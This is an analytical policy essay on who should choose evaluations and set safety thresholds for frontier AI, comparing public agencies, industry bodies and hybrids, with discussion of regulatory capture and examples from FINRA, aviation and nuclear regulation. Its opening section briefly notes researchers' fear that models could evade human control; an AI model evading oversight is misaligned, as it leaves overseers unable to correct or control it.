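# Who Should Choose the Benchmarks and Set the Safety Thresholds for Frontier AI: a Public Agency, an Industry Body or a Hybrid

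## What has to be decided, and by what kinds of body

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the policy literature calls them frontier developers. The models write software, help with research and answer questions on almost any subject, and the same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Some researchers also fear that models could evade human control. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early case for rules, argued that self-regulation by the companies was a useful first step but unlikely to be enough, and that government should help create standards and make companies follow them.

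A safety standard for AI models usually relies on evaluations, meaning any structured tests of what a model can or will do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In others, experts probe a model by hand, or researchers observe how much it helps human volunteers with a task. Setting a standard means deciding which evaluations count and what result is too dangerous. The candidates for making these decisions are a public agency, a body that the industry runs or pays for, and some mixture of the two.

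### Five tasks that need not go together

Debates about who should regulate AI tend to treat five separate tasks as one: defining which models a rule covers, choosing the tests, setting the safety thresholds, running the tests, and enforcing the result.

A statute must first define what it covers. Lawmakers have mostly set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets it at 10²⁵ operations. Any such threshold is rough because risk varies continuously, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines coverage by performance, including models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of general benchmarks. This tracks ability more closely than compute does, but somebody has to choose the benchmarks, and that choice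 affects who is covered. A system with specialised training data could also score poorly on general benchmarks and still be dangerous in one area.

Choosing the tests means deciding which abilities to look for, which tasks to use as proxies for them, and how many tries, which tools and how much computing time the model gets. It also means deciding whether to keep the questions from developers, since a test they have never seen, called a held-out test, is harder to train for. Setting the limit means naming the score, or the level of danger the score represents, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Running the tests requires skilled staff and access to the model, often before release. Enforcement requires legal power, or at least some leverage over the company, to delay a release or impose a penalty.

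One body could do all of this, but it doesn't have to. Anderljung and colleagues separated setting standards, giving regulators visibility into what developers are doing, and securing compliance. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy go further, proposing to split safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation into separately financed functions. Only non-industry money would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", while AI companies would help pay for shared testing tools. They argue that money matters most in defining the standard and rather less in building the testing tools.

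### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a value, fixed in advance, above which a developer has to take further measures. The quantity measured can be closely or only distantly related to the harm people care about.

Compute thresholds are the furthest removed from actual harm. Officials can check training compute easily and can forecast it before training starts. But *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a compute threshold may miss small models with harmful abilities and leave evaluators with too many large, harmless models to test. A capability threshold specifies a dangerous ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers publish their own capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks. A risk threshold limits the likelihood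 and severity of harm. For example, it might require that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain how these fit together. Compute works as a first filter that picks out models worth a closer look. Capability thresholds work as the trigger for safeguards. Risk thresholds, in their scheme, mainly help to decide where the trigger should sit, and the procedure has three steps:

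1. Define how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to actual harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the acceptable amount unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.

From then on, a model triggers the safeguards when its evaluation results reach the capability threshold, so nobody has to estimate, in the week before a release, the probability of a catastrophe.

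*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the middle step. For each way of attacking, expected harm per year is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm from a success. The harm attributable to AI is this product with the model available minus the product without it. Benchmark scores are evidence about these terms, especially P. If a model changes only the success rate, from P₀ to P₁, the extra harm is N × h × (P₁ − P₀). A regulator that sets a limit of R on extra harm per year therefore also sets the highest tolerable success rate, P₀ + R/(N × h). The capability threshold is the benchmark score that corresponds to that rate.

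The algebra is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues put the existing harm from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, based on an estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. They describe their other cyber inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

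### Why a risk threshold is better in principle and worse in practice

Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds first because they are defined by harm to society, which is what the public has a stake in. A capability threshold can be based on the wrong proxy and restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds can also measure the risks from hacking and biology in one unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company does not become strict about one and lax about the other without noticing. A company that fixes its limit beforehand will also find it harder to decide, once the results are in, that the risk was acceptable after all.

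Risk is hard to estimate, however. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might want to misuse them. A strict risk limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and the method leaves them plenty of room to do so. Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but should base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, treating risk estimates as only one input until they improve. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers still mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds.

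Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". The harm from a frontier model would fall largely on people outside the company and its customers, so the company has weaker reasons than a regulator to choose the threshold society would want. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, similarly holds that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that risk thresholds involve hard trade-offs between values, but it calls for a discussion among many parties and does not assign the decision to a regulator.

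The legitimacy argument concerns only the acceptable level of risk. It does not show that a regulator would write better biology tests than a company or a university. Koessler and colleagues themselves describe an arrangement in which regulators mandate the risk threshold and companies work out the capability thresholds. They add that such a regulator would need a great deal of expertise to check the companies' estimates, and might have to make its own.

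### Findings and judgements

Safety limits in older industries are partly a matter of choice. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator uses two limits: a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries with two limits, an operator whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, acceptable yearly probabilities range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Some of that gap reflects differences in what the rules cover, but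 much of the rest must come from how cautious each regulator chose to be, since no measurement could establish which figure is correct.

At a workshop held by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD during the AI Action Summit, some participants warned against relying on these precedents, because frontier models change constantly and have a short record of accidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were discussed. The OECD's write-up, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also records a concern that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it.

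Each of the five tasks mixes the two, in different proportions.

| Task | Technical finding | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Defining which models a rule covers | How well compute or benchmark scores predict dangerous ability | How many harmless models to burden in order to catch a dangerous one |
| Choosing the tests | Whether a test captures the ability in question, and how much its scores vary | Which harms deserve a test, and which kind of attacker to guard against |
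| Setting the limit | How much harm a given ability would probably cause | How much harm to accept in return for the benefits |
| Running the tests | What the model scored | How long to keep looking for an ability that early attempts missed |
| Enforcing the result | Whether the developer's safeguards work | Whether to warn, fine or forbid, and who bears the cost of a mistake |

Choosing the baseline for "extra" risk is partly a policy judgement, although it looks like a statistical question. A developer can compare its new model with a world that has no AI, or with one in which rival models are already on sale. The second comparison makes almost any new model look safer. Koessler and colleagues point out that if companies also include in the baseline the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

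Choosing how many attempts a test allows can involve a value judgement, even though it looks like a technical detail, because the choice can determine whether a model may be released. Suppose that a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of single attempts, and that the rule forbids release if the model succeeds more than 50% of the time. The model is well under the limit if testers allow one attempt. If they instead allow ten independent attempts and count a success when any one of them works, the probability of success rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the rule forbids release. The result changes between three attempts (49%) and four (59%), even though the 50% limit stays the same.

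The choice of tasks can also determine whether a model passes. If the same model succeeds in 5% of single attempts on a harder task set, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is about 40%. It passes again, and it would need fourteen attempts to exceed the limit. A developer that could choose the harder set would not need to argue for a higher limit.

Part of this has a technical answer. Testers can measure how much repeated attempts help, since real attempts may not be independent. If the 20% is an average over a set in which the model always solves one task in five and never solves the others, ten attempts still give 20%. Testers can also ask how many tries a real attacker would get. Someone trying to break into a server can see at once whether an attempt has worked and try again in seconds, while a failed step in a laboratory may waste weeks and expensive materials. But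 the number of attempts to test depends on whether the rule should guard against a patient, well-funded attacker or an impulsive amateur, and that depends on how much protection the public wants.

### The kinds of body

A public agency, such as an aviation or nuclear regulator, acts under statute and answers to elected officials and the courts. A public testing body is also part of government but cannot make binding rules. One example is the UK AI Security Institute, which says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

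An industry body is one that the companies concerned founded, govern or mainly fund. The Frontier Model Forum is the existing example. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, usually funded by its members, that makes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a public agency. American debates often return to the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with competitors on a standards body, a plan that The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes as self-regulatory. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's reported name and says that the companies modelled it on FINRA. Without supervision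 by a public agency, however, the new authority would be an industry body that makes rules, rather than a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA.

A hybrid divides the five tasks between public and private bodies, but the division can vary widely. A legislature might set the risk threshold, leave the tests to a standards organisation, have private auditors run them and give an agency the power to punish. Or the companies might choose both the tests and the limits, while a public body ran the tests and published the scores. The legislature would make the value judgements under the first arrangement, and the companies would make them under the second.

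In December 2026 frontier developers still write most of their own thresholds. The EU and some American states require safety frameworks by law, but the UK has no frontier AI statute and Congress is still considering bills to create a regulator. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027.

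## The theoretical case for each kind of body, and how capture works

### The public agency

A safety threshold sets how much danger a few companies may impose on everyone else. Koessler and colleagues note that choosing one involves judgements such as how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is weak. Companies already make such judgements implicitly whenever they release a model, and most of the people who would be harmed have no say. A public agency acts under a law that elected representatives passed. Courts can review its decisions, and voters can eventually remove the politicians responsible for it. The agency can also consult the public before it picks a number, as American nuclear regulators did in the early 1980s.

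Agencies are slow, though, and struggle to hire qualified people. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, points to civil-service pay scales and rulemaking that takes several years. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They recommend that regulators start mostly with broad principles, such as a requirement that models be safe and secure. Regulators would closely supervise how developers apply these principles and write more specific rules as their own expertise grows. This suits an agency with few specialists, but developers would still pick most of the tests and limits in the early years.

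Politicians can also misuse an agency. Wilf-Townsend gives two examples of official discretion from 2026. In February the Defense Secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some contract terms. In June, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the Commerce Secretary ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, which in practice forced it to withdraw the models. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government had reasons to worry about cyberattacks, but objects that officials acted without published standards and apparently against only one company. However, the officials in both cases used defence and export-control powers rather than a threshold applied by an AI regulator. They would keep those powers whoever set the thresholds, and a published limit might have made the powers harder to use arbitrarily.

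### The industry body

The people who know most about a frontier model work for the company that trained it. An industry body can borrow them, pay market salaries, and replace a test as soon as models become too capable for it. A common safety threshold also reduces the advantage a company gains by being less careful than its rivals.

But the same companies lose money whenever a threshold delays a release. If they set the threshold too high, they collect revenue from the extra months of sales while other people bear most of the harm. Schuett and colleagues say that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, but that their incentives differ from the public interest. Knowing what a model can do also doesn't make anyone better at judging how much harm other people should accept.

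Companies can also undo what they set up. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares who would govern under five proposals. OpenAI's 2023 plan gave most of the work to its own teams, with some outside testers and a deployment board shared with Microsoft. OpenAI has since disbanded one of those teams, which was responsible for aligning AI systems with human intentions.

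Defenders of self-regulation can answer that an industry behaves better when it fears stricter rules. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that companies often follow their trade association's advice because they expect a political backlash and tighter regulation if voluntary arrangements fail. They recommend that governments start with persuasion and self-regulation, then move to harsher measures against companies that don't cooperate. They cite a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found that some agencies had enormous powers, such as the power to close a broadcaster, but almost never used them. The data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others. If the theory is right, though, an industry body works best when a public agency is ready to take over its job, so this defence of self-regulation also supports having a public agency.

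### The hybrid

A hybrid can have one group measure risks and another decide what level is acceptable. Freedman proposes this for the United States in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, which are private assessors with a government licence or accreditation. In his plan, CAISI would set measurement standards and validate evaluations. Competing private assessors would test models against risk thresholds set by Congress or by federal rulemaking, and only the government could fine a company or stop a release. Specialists could then revise a test without reopening the debate about acceptable harm, which legislators could have without understanding every test.

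However, measuring is hard to separate from deciding. Testers who choose settings such as the number of attempts partly determine how strict the threshold is, so the public body would have to fix those settings as well as the limit.

Dividing the work may also make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. Suppose a model passes every test and then helps someone cause a disaster. The legislature can say that it set a reasonable limit, the standards body that the test was the best available, the assessor that it followed the protocol, and the company that its model passed, and all four may be right. A statute could make one body answerable for the whole process, but that body would then need most of the expertise that dividing the work was supposed to spare it.

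American law adds another difficulty. Wilf-Townsend sees signs that the Supreme Court may revive old limits on handing government power to private bodies. Freedman answers that private assessors would only measure. That is convincing as long as an official makes the final decision, but if the law automatically blocked a release whenever a private assessor reported a failing score, the assessor would in effect be exercising government power.

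### What capture is and how to show it

All three arrangements are open to regulatory capture, in which a rule-maker comes to favour the interests of the companies it regulates over the public's. In the best-known account, *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the rules operate mainly for its benefit. This can happen because each company has far more at stake than each citizen. Suppose that a looser AI threshold would save five developers $100 million a year each and add $1 billion a year to the expected harm to Americans. The total loss is twice the gain, but each developer has $100 million at stake and each citizen about $3. Few citizens would think it worth their time to learn about the proposal, while the developers could offer politicians money and organised support. Stigler also conjectured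 that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into such a campaign, and frontier AI is very concentrated.

One of Stigler's examples is a technical limit, the maximum weight of a truck. American states set their own limits in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. He found higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (so that trucks competed with them less), and where more of the roads had good surfaces. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railway. There is no obvious engineering reason for that difference. But road quality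 is a good reason to vary a weight limit, so the statistics are consistent with a mixture of private pressure and sensible policy.

According to ProMarket (2021), economists soon replaced the strong version of capture theory with one in which many interests compete and negotiate. In this version, the industry is sure to be heard, but other groups can also win if they organise.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists assert capture far more often than they demonstrate it. A favourite piece of evidence is a letter of 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, assured a railway president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to see things the railways' way. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records only a prediction by an interested party. They think a claim of capture needs three things:

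1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

If a developer lobbied for an easier biology test and a regulator adopted it, that would not be enough to show that the regulator had been captured, because the easier test might measure real danger better than the harder one.

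New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss have doubts about the evidence for their best American candidate, the old Civil Aeronautics Board. Capture is even harder to show in frontier AI, because until someone with authority states how much risk is acceptable, critics have no agreed figure they can use to show that a threshold has drifted. Publishing a risk threshold early would therefore make capture easier to detect, even if risk estimates were too poor for regulators to rely on in daily decisions.

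### A toy model of a biased rule-maker

In a toy model with invented numbers, a rule-maker chooses a level of strictness, s. Expected harm is 100/s and the cost of compliance is s, so the total loss to society is 100/s + s. The rule-maker instead minimises 100/s + w × s, where w is the weight it puts on compliance costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 10/√w.

| Rule-maker | w | Strictness chosen | Expected harm | Compliance cost | True total |
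|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Leans towards industry | 4 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Over-cautious | 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The industry-leaning rule-maker doubles the harm but raises the total by only a quarter, because companies save 5 while the public loses 10. The over-cautious rule-maker wastes just as much in total, but companies bear the loss. Carpenter and Moss allow that activists or trade unions who value safety more than the public does could also capture a regulator.

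A biased rule may still be much better than none. If companies without any rule chose a strictness of 1, the total would be 101. Carpenter and Moss use the term "weak capture" for cases where special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. They suspect that weak capture is common, and they think the right response is to reduce it rather than give up on regulating.

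In the same model, a slow agency can do as much damage as a biased industry body. Suppose that models become more dangerous and expected harm rises to 400/s, so that the best strictness is now 20. An unbiased agency that has not updated its rule is still at 10. A fast industry body with w = 4 recalculates and also arrives at 10, since √(400/4) = 10. The true total is 50 in both cases, against a possible 40. An advocate of either arrangement therefore has to show that its weakness is the smaller one.

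The model leaves out a great deal. Nobody knows the real harm curve, and the companies that know most about it have reasons to describe it favourably. A threshold has many settings, so a rule can be strict on paper but easy to pass. The model treats leniency and over-caution as equally harmful, which would be wrong if a single disaster were irreversible. It also omits the benefits people lose when a useful AI system arrives late, and the effect of compliance costs on competition.

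### How influence reaches tests and thresholds

Money is the most obvious channel for capture. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by Esther Duflo and her co-authors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically underreported it. When other auditors were randomly assigned, paid fixed fees from a common pool and monitored more closely, they reported more accurately and pollution fell. These terms changed together, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of payment, but it suggests that a company should not choose and pay its own auditor. An AI assessor that hopes for repeat business has a similar reason to stop testing early, and outsiders can't easily check how hard it tried to draw out a dangerous ability. A body that sets safety thresholds would also be safer if funded by a compulsory levy rather than voluntary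 contributions, which companies can withdraw after an unwelcome decision.

Even a rule-maker with its own money needs information from the companies. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) describes policymakers' growing reliance on industry for data, information and cooperation as a weakness that sophisticated interest groups can exploit. This reliance is greater in frontier AI because the company holds the model as well as the data about it. By the time a regulator drafts a test, a developer may have tried many versions and know which ones its model will pass. It can then recommend those without saying anything false. A tester whose access to the next model depends on the company's goodwill also has a reason to soften its report on the current one, which a legal right of access would remove. For risk estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different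 outside assessor. One might estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it. Dividing the steps makes it harder for anyone to steer the final figure.

A regulator's staff can bring industry influence as well as expertise. In the Australian study, regulators were more likely to cooperate with companies, and less likely to prosecute them, when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept dealing with the same companies, and when many inspectors came from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that these conditions encourage both useful cooperation and capture. A frontier AI regulator would probably meet all of them from the start. Regulators usually guard against capture by rotating staff, but one with only a handful of people who can judge a biology test can't easily move them to other work. Staff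 may also leave for industry jobs, though that alone doesn't prove capture. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and left about a year later for a senior job at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in such a case but unproven.

Officials can also come to see things as the industry does without any money or job changing hands. The Roosevelt Institute argues that policymakers who share the social background of business elites tend to share their assessments. James Kwak calls this cultural capture in his chapter on the financial crisis in Carpenter and Moss's volume. A shared outlook could affect which harms officials think are worth testing for. It could also affect the baseline, because officials who spend their days with developers may find it natural to compare a new model with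 rivals already on sale, which is the more lenient comparison. This might not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's main definition, which requires intent on the industry's part, but the threshold would be just as loose as if the industry had intended it.

The last channel can make rules stricter. Stigler thought that every industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of new competitors, and noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Useful safety rules can have a similar effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: drug approval, whose costs large companies bear more easily than small innovators, and the banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to leave the market. If compulsory AI tests cost $20 million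 per model, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue to test one model, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half.

A large developer that lobbies for demanding tests may be acting from public spirit, self-interest or both. The politics of regulation don't always favour the largest companies. In Stigler's own figures for oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. He expected this pattern in regulated industries with many firms, but frontier AI has few. Exempting smaller developers would protect them, provided that lawmakers set the cutoff with dangerous abilities in mind and don't let the largest companies choose it.

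### Public-interest groups as a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public-interest group a formal role beside the regulator and the company, an arrangement they call tripartism. The group would see all the information that the regulator sees, join the regulator's negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. It could then act against a company that breaks the rules and expose a regulator that ignores violations. Companies can capture such groups too, so several groups would compete for the role, and a group's members could replace a representative who became too friendly with the industry.

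A group can have an effect without attending every meeting. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991) describes an Australian consumer federation that, in the early 1980s, had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it might still step in.

This arrangement would be harder to apply to frontier AI. A held-out test loses its value once the questions circulate, and the details of a biology test could be dangerous, so a group could not share everything with its members. The group would also compete for the same scarce experts. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical. They designed the basic version for applying existing rules, and say that making the rules would require wider participation. A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues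 that they underestimate the subtle influence of interest groups and doubts that their reforms would serve the general welfare.

### Gadinis's argument against a White House regulator

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) concludes that any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House, as every agency except the Federal Reserve now does. He points to *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the Supreme Court held that the president may fire a federal trade commissioner despite a law limiting such removals. Three months after that ruling, in September 2026, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which Gadinis took as a warning.

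He would rather build on what the companies already have. They publish safety frameworks and let some outsiders test models before release, and Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. He argues that they lack a written standard and independent auditors to check that each company meets it. His model is accounting. In 1973 professional bodies founded a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and he calls it a "club" for its first quarter of a century. Then the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 the standards board had full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has no other power over it.

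Gadinis is right about presidential control. Even before the ruling, an executive order required independent agencies to submit draft regulations for review, with an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025). But his point applies only to American federal agencies, not to a state regulator, the British government or the European Commission. And on one view, control by an elected president provides the democratic authority that a threshold needs. The danger is that unpublished, case-by-case decisions would let a president loosen the limit for a company he favours or tighten it for one he dislikes.

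Gadinis's remedy depends on public power more than he allows. The accounting club reformed because the SEC forced it to, 28 years after the club was founded, and the SEC now answers to the president as well. Auditors also need a supervisor, which for corporate auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In January 2026 the SEC's chair announced new officials for the board. *Donald Trump Is Kneecapping Corporate Oversight* (2026), an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, describes them as Trump loyalists and former executives of the companies they will oversee. The episode shows that politicians can influence the supervision of auditors, which is the other half of Gadinis's design. It is not evidence that they control accounting standards, because the board does not set those.

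Accounting is also an imperfect model for setting limits on danger. Accounting standards govern how companies report their finances, whereas AI thresholds determine how much risk is imposed on people outside the company. A board of independent experts would be free of the influence of industry money, but it would have no mandate to decide how many expected deaths are acceptable. His design therefore suits choosing benchmarks better than setting thresholds. Gadinis also says that the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own arrangements almost intact, and presents this as evidence that good governance comes before law. But a regulator that depended on the industry for its ideas might have copied them too. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence of what European lawmakers would otherwise have done.

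Wilf-Townsend starts from the same ruling and reaches a more modest conclusion. He thinks private assessors can provide a partial buffer, because a president could not dismiss their leaders, but he would keep a federal agency in charge of final oversight. He also warns that a badly built private system could easily be worse than a well-structured agency. An anonymous commenter on Freedman's article asks what would make an administration respect a measurement it dislikes. Probably nothing would, if the law left the final decision to the president. But a published standard and an independent test result would at least let Congress, the courts and the public see that he had overridden them.

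## What other industries show

In other industries, companies and governments have shared these tasks for decades, and some of these arrangements have failed in well-documented ways. No country has run two versions of the same regulator side by side, so the history shows how an arrangement can fail more clearly than which arrangement is best. The four American cases below differ mainly in who controls the safety limit and who pays the testers.

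| Industry | Who sets the limit | Who tests | Who pays the testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockbroking | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | FINRA | The brokerage firms |
| Credit ratings | Each rating agency | The same agency | The company whose bonds it rates |
| Aircraft design | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | FAA staff, and manufacturers' employees acting for the FAA | The government pays FAA staff, and manufacturers pay their own |
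| Nuclear power | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | NRC inspectors, and an industry body's review teams | Plant operators, through compulsory fees to the NRC and dues to the industry body |

### Stockbrokers and FINRA

The SEC has worked through self-regulatory organisations since 1934, according to an article in Lawfare. One of these, FINRA, oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people. Smith (2026), its head of complex investigations, described it to a congressional committee as a not-for-profit body whose mission is to protect investors and the integrity of markets. FINRA can investigate its members, rule on violations, fine firms and bar them from the industry. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that most brokers could not operate in practice without belonging to it.

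Under section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, FINRA can't change a rule without filing the proposed change with the SEC. The SEC's control was looser until 1975, when Congress responded to gaps in self-regulation by giving the SEC more power to review and alter private regulators' rules, write its own and enforce the law directly. In 2024, in a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not lawfully expel a firm through its fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI standards body with the power to block a release would probably face the same objection.

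Member firms fund FINRA, so its board must have more public governors than industry ones to limit the firms' influence. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors develop their own conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift as a result.

FINRA's record is disputed, and the most useful part of the dispute for AI concerns a numerical threshold. FINRA's Rule 4111 is meant to pick out firms with a history of misconduct before they harm more investors. It works in five steps:

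1. Each year FINRA counts six kinds of warning sign at every firm as of 1 June. They include past penalties, pending investigations and brokers who used to work for expelled firms.
2. It divides each count by the number of brokers registered with the firm during the past year, and compares the result with a published threshold for firms of that size.
3. A firm that reaches two or more thresholds becomes a candidate, as long as pending matters are not the only reason.
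4. FINRA's staff check whether the numbers reflect a real risk. A firm that qualifies for the first time may dismiss brokers to get back under the thresholds.
5. FINRA labels the remaining firms "restricted" and makes them set money aside in an account they cannot freely use.

From June 2023, FINRA could publicly label firms as restricted. *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen, 2024) reported that SLCG Economic Consulting searched FINRA's database nine months later and found none. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) adds that SLCG found no restricted firms in the first year, although at least 13 appeared to qualify on public information. A FINRA spokesperson, responding to the count of zero and not to the 13 firms, declined to tell Rozen whether FINRA had restricted any firm and said the process was "ongoing".

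SLCG often supplies expert witnesses for investors who sue brokers, so it has an interest in the answer. Its count also could not account for the fourth step, in which staff may excuse a firm for good reasons. Lawyers for brokerages told Rozen that their clients had done all they could to stay away from the threshold, and that some had used the chance to dismiss brokers. A count of zero could therefore mean that the rule was deterring firms or that FINRA was reluctant to use it, and FINRA published too little for outsiders to tell which.

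FINRA has since used the rule, restricting at least two firms in February 2026. Both asked for a hearing. According to FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (2026), one of them, Spartan, had 12 pending matters among 110 brokers, or 0.109 per broker, more than twice the threshold of 0.05. It had also reached the threshold for brokers from expelled firms. But in July FINRA's own hearing officer sent the case back and told the staff to recheck their dates and counts.

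She was also troubled by how the staff had set the deposit. They placed it within a range of 5% to 10%, using the firm's pay and revenue and three questions about its quality. Spartan could look up the threshold, but the published rule included neither the range nor the questions. Software had first used the wrong financial quarters. When the staff corrected the mistake, they raised the deposit from $1,135,000 to $1,851,000 without telling Spartan why. An AI developer would be in the same position if a regulator published a maximum score for a biology test without saying how many attempts a model would get.

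The other firm, Reid & Rudiger, had nine brokers. On 29 June, in FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026), a different hearing officer upheld the restriction and a deposit of $133,000. The decision hardly mattered by then, because FINRA had expelled the firm twelve days earlier for churning, as Kelly reported in *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (2026). Churning means trading a customer's account excessively to earn commissions.

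This rule was slow, although advocates of industry bodies often promise speed. FINRA (2020) filed it with the SEC in November 2020, and the SEC approved it the following summer. The two cases used data from June 2025, and hearing officers were still deciding them more than a year later. Much of that time went to giving the firms a fair chance to respond, which a public agency would also have to do. But a frontier developer may replace its model several times a year, so a threshold enforced at this pace would often apply to a model the company had already withdrawn.

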